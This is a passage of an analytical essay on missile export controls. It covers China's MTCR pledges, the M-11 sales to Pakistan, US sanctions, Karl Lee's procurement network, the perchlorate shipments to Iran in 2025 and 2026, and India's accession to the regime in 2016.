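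The phrase "inherently capable" addressed a dispute over the M-11, which reportedly flew 280 km with an 800 kg warhead. China had argued that the missile fell 20 km short of the 300 km threshold. The United States replied that the threshold applied to the missile's range with a 500 kg payload, which was more than 300 km.

A small cut in warhead weight can bring a missile's range up to the 300 km threshold. The idealised missile described earlier flies about 280 km with an 800 kg warhead and about 355 km with 500 kg. It reaches 300 km with about 715 kg, so removing roughly a tenth of the warhead is enough. The M-11's actual masses were different, but the same reasoning applied to it. Under the 1994 wording, a missile counted if it could generate enough energy to carry 500 kg for 300 km, whatever its maker advertised or had demonstrated in tests.

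The Congressional Research Service took this to mean that both governments now officially regarded the M-11 as covered. Wolfsthal was more cautious, pointing out that Qian and his aides never mentioned the M-11 or admitted that it met the test. His caution was justified, because China could accept the test and still dispute the M-11's measurements.

A bigger weakness was that China had promised only to stop exporting complete missiles, when both rounds of American sanctions had been for components. According to the State Department's fact sheet, a Chinese commitment to control "missile-related exports" under the current Guidelines was left to a later stage of talks. Until then, Washington could object to component sales only by citing China's older and vaguer promise to follow the regime. The fact sheet contradicts some contemporary accounts. *US, China Sign Agreement on Missile Exports*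 (Scherr, 1994) reported that Christopher described a "global and verifiable" ban that extended to missile components, and Cornwell wrote in The Independent that China had agreed to stop selling missile technology to Pakistan.

Clinton waived the sanctions on 1 November 1994. In June 1995, newspapers reported a CIA finding that China had delivered M-11 parts to Pakistan in the previous three months. The agency had reportedly also found that dozens or perhaps hundreds of missile guidance systems had gone to Iran between mid-1994 and mid-1995. In August 1996 the Washington Post reported that China was supplying blueprints and equipment for a missile factory in Pakistan. The Chinese foreign ministry called the report "entirely groundless", but the US Secretary of Defense confirmed the factory's existence in a 1997 report. The Guidelines forbid even partners to export a factory for Category I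 missiles.

### What the US government would say about the M-11s

For most of the 1990s, American officials would not formally conclude that Pakistan had complete M-11s, although most US intelligence agencies reportedly believed it did. In July 1995 the Washington Post reported that these agencies believed more than 30 of the missiles were in crates at Sargodha Air Base. Their evidence came from intercepted communications, human sources and satellite photographs of the crates, but they had no photograph of a missile outside its crate. China and Pakistan denied any transfer of M-11s.

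Kan (2002) reports in *China's Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* that Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, testified to the Senate in June 1998 that China had delivered 34 M-11s in November 1992. In September 1999 the CIA publicly confirmed that Pakistan had the missiles. The State Department responded five days later that it required a "high standard of evidence" and had not yet decided whether sanctions were due.

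The Clinton administration had a practical reason to hesitate as well as a legal one. A finding that China had sold complete missiles would have required the heavier Category I sanctions, which block exports of everything on the Munitions List. Congress had voted in 1998 to put satellites back on that list, so the finding would have stopped the launches for at least two years unless the president waived the sanctions. According to a press report that Kan cites, Senator Jesse Helms agreed in 1999 to the confirmation of Robert Einhorn, Clinton's nominee to run non-proliferation policy at the State Department, in return for a decision within six months. The Senate confirmed Einhorn that November, and the decision took another year.

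On 21 November 2000, the State Department announced that Chinese entities had transferred Category I and Category II items to Pakistan and Category II items to Iran. Its spokesman, Richard Boucher, did not specify which Category I items, a term that covers major subsystems and production facilities as well as complete missiles. The Congressional Research Service treats the announcement as a determination that China had supplied complete M-11s, and The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* states the 1992 sale as fact. Given the CIA's public confirmation, the Chinese and Pakistani denials are hard to believe.

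### The pledge of November 2000

By then the Clinton administration had spent more than two years looking for a broader deal. A secret White House memo of March 1998, which the Washington Times printed, proposed supporting China's entry into the regime, lifting the Tiananmen ban on satellite exports altogether and raising the launch quota. After a summit with Clinton that year, Jiang said China would "actively consider joining".

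Such an offer soon became much harder to defend in Washington. In April 1998 the New York Times reported that prosecutors were investigating whether Hughes and another satellite maker, Loral, had helped China diagnose a failed launch in 1996. Critics feared that the same advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, and Congress tightened control of satellite exports in response. In February 2000 the administration stopped reviewing applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets. Boucher later explained that normal licensing had to wait until the government had settled the sanctions question.

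*China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions* (Scoblic, 2000) reports that Einhorn and a White House official led months of talks and that Clinton and Jiang approved the result at a summit in Brunei. On 21 November a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson announced that China had "no intention to assist, in any way, any country" in developing ballistic missiles able to carry 500 kg for 300 km (*China Missile Export & US Sanctions Announcements*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 2000). The words "in any way" covered the parts and know-how missing from the 1994 ban. China also promised to publish a list of controlled items, including dual-use ones, and to require licences for them. It would take special care in examining exports to countries developing such missiles, even when the items were not on the list.

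Less than an hour later, Boucher announced the American side of the bargain. The United States waived the sanctions that the law required for past Chinese help to Pakistan and Iran, but the waiver did not cover future transfers. It imposed sanctions on the Pakistani and Iranian recipients, though these had little economic effect. It would also resume processing licences for launches in China, without promising to approve them, and restart talks on extending a launch-trade agreement due to expire in 2001.

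The new pledge was the most detailed of the three, but it left gaps. It did not name the MTCR, and it covered only ballistic missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, so it omitted cruise missiles and the smaller rockets for chemical or biological weapons that the partners had added in 1993. China gave no date for the control list, which it published in August 2002. The pledge also did not mention contracts already signed, and Kan reports that Beijing later insisted on exempting them. In September 2001 the George W. Bush administration found that a Chinese company had sent more missile components to Pakistan. The resulting sanctions again blocked satellite exports to the whole Chinese space industry.

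### Why Beijing kept making pledges

The first pledge is the hardest to explain because China was under several pressures at once. The Congressional Research Service lists China's isolation after Tiananmen, alarm over Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the missile sanctions and the fear of losing most-favoured-nation status. That status, which the president had to renew every year, gave Chinese goods normal US tariffs.

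Some of these pressures then eased. In 1993 Clinton attached human rights conditions, but none on weapons, to the next renewal of China's trade status, and in 1994 he dropped the link to human rights. China's isolation had also eased by 1994, when the American secretaries of state and commerce both visited Beijing. By the time of the November 2000 pledge, Congress had passed a bill to make normal trade relations permanent. One American official told Scoblic that the pledge might partly be a gesture of thanks for the administration's work on that bill. Scoblic adds that China may also have wanted to head off a Senate bill requiring sanctions for Chinese missile exports, though its supporters had failed to pass it.

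Yuan's *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (2002) gives more weight to China's concern for its international image. This explanation fits China's decision to join the NPT in 1992 better than its missile pledges. Li Peng personally announced that China would join the treaty but avoided associating himself with the MTCR. China's 1995 white paper on arms control discussed its nuclear, chemical and biological commitments but did not mention its promise to follow the MTCR. A government that had made the promise mainly to improve its reputation would probably have publicised it.

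American restrictions held up Chinese satellite launches in 1991, 1993 and 2000, and in the first two deals China said that its promise would take effect only after the sanctions were lifted. The sums involved make the launches a plausible motive for China's pledges. According to a 1994 press report, Pakistan had paid $83 million towards its M-11 contract and agreed to pay another $15 million. The $98 million total is about what China could charge for two launches, and the 1989 agreement allowed nine. The missile figures are incomplete and the launch figures are gross revenue, but they suggest that the Chinese aerospace industry had more to lose from a launch ban than from giving up the M-11.

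The prospect of launches can explain why China signed, but not why the shipments continued. One reason they continued is that China rarely had to choose between launches and shipments. The 1991 sanctions lasted nine months and the 1993 sanctions fourteen, and American companies pressed for the launches to resume. China also had political reasons to sell, since Pakistan was a close ally and missile sales gave Beijing something to bargain with over American arms for Taiwan. Yuan considered the evidence on whether sanctions had changed Chinese behaviour inconclusive, but thought that penalties and economic benefits together had had some effect.

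Bowen offers another explanation for the gap between China's promises and its exports, that Chinese arms companies could largely ignore the foreign ministry. This was probably true of some sales, but it is more likely that Beijing kept the narrow promise it made in 1994 and allowed much of what that promise left out. After the 1994 statement, the US government made no public finding that China exported complete missiles, while reports of component shipments continued. Complete missiles are easier to detect, which may explain part of the difference, but companies outside Beijing's control would have had little reason to respect the exact limits of a diplomatic text.

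## China outside and India inside since 2000

On 25 August 2002, two months before President Jiang met George W. Bush, China published the missile export rules it had promised in November 2000. Under the rules, a registered exporter applies for a licence to the Ministry of Commerce, which has 45 days to review the application and may consult the foreign ministry and the military. Cases that could seriously affect national security go to the State Council, China's cabinet, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. Customs officers check the licence before the goods leave.

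The control list is "virtually identical" to the Annex, according to the Arms Control Association's *China's Export Controls*. Huang (2012), in *Bridging the gap*, a study for the British government, judged China's rules stricter than the regime's in some fields. Article 16 forbids a company to export any item, listed or not, if it knows or should know that the buyer will use the item directly in a programme for weapons of mass destruction. The MTCR partners did not agree to adopt such catch-all controls until 2003, so China was slightly ahead of them on this point.

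The differences lay mostly in how officials applied the rules. The Arms Control Association found that Chinese officials took a very narrow view of which dual-use goods had military uses, especially when the buyer was in a country like Iran. The rules did not cover brokers, who arrange sales without handling the goods, and gave customs no clear power over shipments passing through China. A 2004 law also made it doubtful whether officials could stop an export on suspicion alone. China passed a broader Export Control Law in 2020 and detailed dual-use regulations in 2024, which, according to SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, brought its lists closer to those of the international regimes.

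### The application of 2004

After an invitation from the regime's Polish chair, China wrote to the partners in mid-2004. According to Huang, China wrote only that it was ready to consider applying, but most accounts treat the letter as an application. The partners met in Seoul that October and "failed to reach a consensus". In Madrid in September 2005, they decided not to take up the question.

US and British officials told the Arms Control Association that the obstacle to China's admission was its enforcement. Russia and Britain were more willing than the United States to acknowledge progress, but all the partners thought China had to do more to block sensitive exports. In late 2004, the United States had again sanctioned two large state companies, Norinco and China Great Wall, for helping Iran. Huang writes that the United States was the most prominent opponent and that Chinese officials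 felt their gesture of goodwill had not been returned.

They had some grounds for surprise, since a doubtful export record evidently did not always keep a country out of such groups when Washington wanted it in. In the same year, China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), a similar arrangement for nuclear exports that also admits members by consensus. The Congressional Research Service records that the Bush administration supported China's application even though China had just signed a contract to build a second power reactor in Pakistan.

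China is still outside the MTCR. It keeps in contact with the regime, but between 2021 and 2024 it sponsored three UN resolutions to complain that export controls place "undue restrictions" on peaceful trade.

### What China has exported since

No government has publicly confirmed that China has sold a complete ballistic missile above the threshold since the M-11s. The most serious allegation is that Saudi Arabia received the DF-21, a medium-range missile, in 2007. China has not confirmed the sale, which would have broken its 1994 promise outright. Iran Watch, a project of an American non-proliferation group, argues that such a sale could not have happened without the state's involvement. In 2019, private analysts spotted a factory for solid-fuel rocket engines in Saudi Arabia and thought it possible that Chinese engineers had helped to build it. If they did, the same argument applies.

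The record on parts and materials is much worse. In June 2006 the US Treasury sanctioned China Precision Machinery, the company that had sold the M-11, for supplying MTCR-controlled goods to the makers of Iran's solid-fuel missiles. Between 2009 and the start of 2015, the Obama administration sanctioned entities in China 18 times for weapons proliferation. In 2014 Wuhan Sanjiang, part of a state missile company, shipped defence goods to the Pakistani organisation that develops the Shaheen ballistic missiles. In 2017 it sent parts suitable for missile launchers to another Pakistani buyer, and the Treasury sanctioned it for selling Iran more than $1 million worth of navigation equipment and sensors. In January 2022 the United States penalised three more Chinese companies, but Associated Press' *US hits Chinese defense companies with sanctions* (2022) reported that Washington did not specify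 what they had done.

China has also sold Pakistan and Saudi Arabia large armed drones at or near the Category I threshold, along with the means to make them. These sales are hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, but China's 1994 and 2000 pledges covered only ground-to-ground and ballistic missiles.

### Karl Lee

The best-documented private supplier is Li Fangwei, known as Karl Lee, a businessman from Dalian. From 2006 until at least 2014, he sold Iran's missile makers gyroscopes, accelerometers, graphite cylinders and high-strength steel through a changing set of front companies. A New York prosecutor indicted him on 118 counts in April 2009, because his payments had passed through the city's banks. Federal prosecutors also charged him in 2014, and the State Department offered $5 million for information leading to his arrest. The department also sanctioned him twelve times between 2010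 and May 2019. None of this forced Lee to stop, since he lived in China and could trade under another company's name.

Liu (2018), in *Karl Lee, where is he now?*, used Chinese court records, company registers and trade data to show that Lee and his relatives were still in business. Lee may have gone to prison soon afterwards, though the evidence is circumstantial. A German documentary found a neighbour who said he had, and Lawfare's *Can the US Use Its Long Arm to Stop a Technology Hemorrhage?* relays the suggestion that Beijing jailed him in 2019 under a secret deal with Washington.

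Karl Lee's network seems to have outlasted him. *Karl Lee's Network Lives On* (Krzyzaniak, 2023) describes an American indictment accusing an employee of one of Lee's companies of a scheme to supply Iran with isostatic graphite between March 2019 and September 2022. This dense graphite withstands extreme heat, so it is useful for rocket nozzles and the nose tips of warheads. The Annex controls some grades of it under Category II.

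### The perchlorate shipments of 2025 and 2026

The most recent dispute concerns sodium perchlorate, which, The Jerusalem Post points out, is not on the Annex. Manufacturers use it to make ammonium perchlorate, a controlled chemical used in solid rocket fuel. The conversion is a simple exchange with an ammonium salt, and a tonne of sodium perchlorate yields up to about 960 kg of ammonium perchlorate. A buyer who can do this step domestically has little need to import the controlled chemical.

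In April 2025 the State Department announced sanctions on a network in Iran and China that had bought sodium perchlorate for Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Iran Watch's *New Sanctions Targeting Iran’s Ballistic Missile Program* (2025). A second round two weeks later targeted help with making carbon fibre. The Treasury acted against the perchlorate network under an executive order aimed at weapons proliferators. The missile sanctions law of 1990 would have been little use because it covers only items on the Annex.

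The trade continued after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cites a Washington Post report from early March that two Iranian state-owned ships had left the Chinese port of Gaolan, probably carrying sodium perchlorate. By 3 April four such ships had docked in Iran, according to *China Fuelling Iran's Ballistic Missiles* (Yan, 2026). Nobody has published an inspection of the cargo, so the identification rests on the port's chemical terminals, shipping data and satellite images. The United States sanctioned a Chinese supplier of carbon fibre in May and a procurement network in China and Hong Kong in August. On 29 September it announced penalties on 13 people and companies, some in China (Shalal, 2026, *US imposes sanctions on 13 tied to Iran weapons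 procurement*).

Four days before the war, Irish, Hafezi and Finch (2026) reported in *Iran Nears Deal to Buy Supersonic Anti-Ship Missiles from China* that Iran was close to buying the CM-302, a Chinese cruise missile. Its advertised range is about 290 km, about 10 km below the regime's threshold. China denied the report.

### Can't or won't?

One interpretation of this record is that Beijing wants to stop the trade but is unable to, and a good deal of evidence from the early 2000s supports it. The Arms Control Association described agencies with overlapping powers, heavy reliance on foreign intelligence to discover illegal sales, and a customs post on the North Korean border that had no equipment to scan vehicles. In 2004 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency testified that some Chinese entities had helped missile and nuclear programmes without their government's knowledge. Much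 of the trade was also moving from state companies to small private ones, which are harder to monitor.

That explanation fits the later cases poorly. Foreign governments had told China exactly who Lee was, and he went on trading from the same city for at least nine years after his first indictment. Wuhan Sanjiang is state-owned. The ships at Gaolan, a Chinese port, were Iranian and already under US sanctions. Isaac Kardon of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by the shipping news site gCaptain, listed ways officials could have delayed the ships and called letting them sail "a deliberate policy choice".

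China's own export controls are further evidence that it can police its exporters when it wants to. Since 2023 it has required licences for a growing list of critical minerals, and European buyers have complained that officials ask for product images and even photographs of production lines. The comparison isn't exact, because a few large mineral producers are easier to police than thousands of chemical traders. But a government that can demand such detail from foreign buyers can also hold a ship in port. Weak enforcement probably accounts for many of the small sales, both past and present, while tolerance is the better explanation where Beijing knew the seller or the ship. If China did jail Lee in 2019, that would also suggest it can act when it sees a reason to.

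Beijing rejects both readings. Its foreign ministry calls the perchlorate exports normal trade and opposes sanctions that the UN has not authorised. In April 2026 a spokesman dismissed reports of planned arms supplies to Iran as "baseless smears" and said that China applies strict controls under its own laws, according to The Express Tribune (2026). The reply is correct about the Annex but less convincing about China's catch-all rule, which was written for unlisted goods. China could answer that the rule covers only weapons of mass destruction and that Iran's missiles have carried conventional warheads. That reading of Article 16 would be defensible, but it would also let a supplier support nearly any missile programme whose owner has not yet built a nuclear weapon.

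### India and the cryogenic engine

India was originally one of the countries the regime was meant to hold back. In May 1989 it tested the Agni, a ballistic missile whose first stage came from the SLV-3 satellite launcher. American negotiators had warned about this kind of conversion.

The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) also wanted to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. For this it needed a cryogenic upper stage, which burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. The exhaust leaves the engine at about 4.5 km per second, nearly twice as fast as in the idealised missile described earlier, so the stage adds nearly twice the speed for the same ratio of full to empty mass. In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet agency that sold space technology abroad, for two engines and the know-how to build more.

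The United States objected that this was a Category I transfer, and in May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on both organisations. India replied that nobody would put such an engine in a weapon. Liquid hydrogen boils at −253 °C, so crews can't store it in a missile and must fuel the rocket shortly before launch. India already had solid and storable liquid fuels for its missiles. India also suspected that the United States had a commercial motive, because American and French companies had offered engines of their own.

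India had the stronger technical argument, but the Annex makes no distinction based on how well an engine suits a missile. If India had been given an exception, it would have been hard to refuse one to the next buyer with a satellite programme.

Russia, which had inherited the contract, gave way in July 1993 and agreed to sell India finished engines, eventually seven, but not the technology to make them. In September the United States agreed to let Russia launch up to eight American-built or American-equipped satellites into high orbits by 2000, and Russia promised to follow the Guidelines. It became a partner in 1995. The United States had thus used access to the launch market to get Russia to restrain its exports, as it was doing with China.

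India first flew a Russian cryogenic stage in 2001 and succeeded with one of its own in January 2014. The denial set India's space programme back by years, though the difficulty of the engine itself caused some of the delay. The denial did little to slow the Agni missile, which used other fuels.

### From target to partner

India's position changed because the United States wanted India as a strategic partner. In a joint statement of 18 July 2005, the United States offered civil nuclear cooperation, although India had never signed the NPT and had tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In return, India promised to separate its civilian reactors from its weapons complex and to align its export controls with those of the MTCR and the NSG. India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction that year and declared its adherence to the MTCR Guidelines and Annex in 2008.

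Following the MTCR's rules did not by itself give India the protection that US missile sanctions law gives an "MTCR adherent". When Congress authorised the nuclear agreement with India in 2006, it stated in the act that India was not an adherent for the purposes of that law. Membership would give India this protection, and in November 2010 President Obama announced that the United States would support India's entry into the MTCR and three other export control regimes.

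India applied in June 2015. At the partners' meeting in Rotterdam that October, one government, reportedly Italy's, withheld its consent over a dispute unrelated to missiles. India was holding one of two Italian marines it accused of shooting dead two fishermen off Kerala in 2012. In spring 2016 an international tribunal called for the marine's return while the case continued, and he flew home at the end of May. No partner objected when India's application came up again, and India joined on 27 June 2016 as the 35th partner.

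The veto may have added to the pressure on India, but the tribunal's order is enough to explain the marine's release. The episode does show that a single government can hold up an applicant for its own reasons without having to defend them in public.

### BrahMos

Membership gave India a vote and a share of the partners' information about suspicious purchases. It also made India a legal adherent, which reduced the risk of American sanctions for foreign companies that supplied its missile programme. India did not have to give up the Agni, whereas Argentina had scrapped Condor II before joining. Membership did not give India any right to the other partners' technology.

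BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile that India developed with Russia from 1998, illustrates what changed when India joined the regime. The original version carried a warhead of 200 to 300 kg and had an advertised range of 290 km, just inside the regime's limits. Within months of India's accession, the two countries agreed to extend the range, and in March 2017 India tested a version with a range of about 450 km.

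Many commentators treated the extension of BrahMos's range as a direct result of India's membership. The Guidelines give little support for this, since they apply the same rules to sales between partners as to sales to outsiders. A missile with such a light warhead might well have remained in Category II even at the longer range, in which case Russia could have approved the work before 2016. Membership more likely made the decision easier politically, because Russia would no longer face the embarrassment of helping an outsider extend a missile's range past 300 km. As an exporter, India has kept to 290 km, the same range China chose for the CM-302. It supplied the 290 km version when it sold BrahMos to the Philippines in 2022.

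### What a seat is worth

On paper, the two countries made similar commitments. China's pledges left gaps, but by 2002 its control list nearly matched the Annex, and it had a catch-all rule. India's adherence in 2008 was more complete. India differed from China more in having American support and no comparable history of missile sales. It received a nuclear agreement and then membership, while China received sanctions relief and satellite launches, which Washington later withheld again.

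Any MTCR partner can veto new members and changes to the Annex, but not anyone else's exports. If the partners added sodium perchlorate to the Annex, Chinese sellers would face the 1990 sanctions and China would have had no say in the decision. As a partner, China could block the addition. It would also see the intelligence that other governments share about suspicious purchases, some of which would concern Chinese companies. Those are strong reasons for the present partners to keep China out. But while China is outside the regime, partners need not tell it when they refuse a sale, so a Chinese company may fill the order without its government knowing that others had turned it down.

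In June 2016, days before India joined the MTCR, China led the opposition that kept it out of the NSG. China had been a member of that group since 2004 and could veto new applicants. It argued that members should first agree on rules for states that had not signed the NPT. Because India is now in the MTCR and China is not, any new Chinese application would need India's consent.
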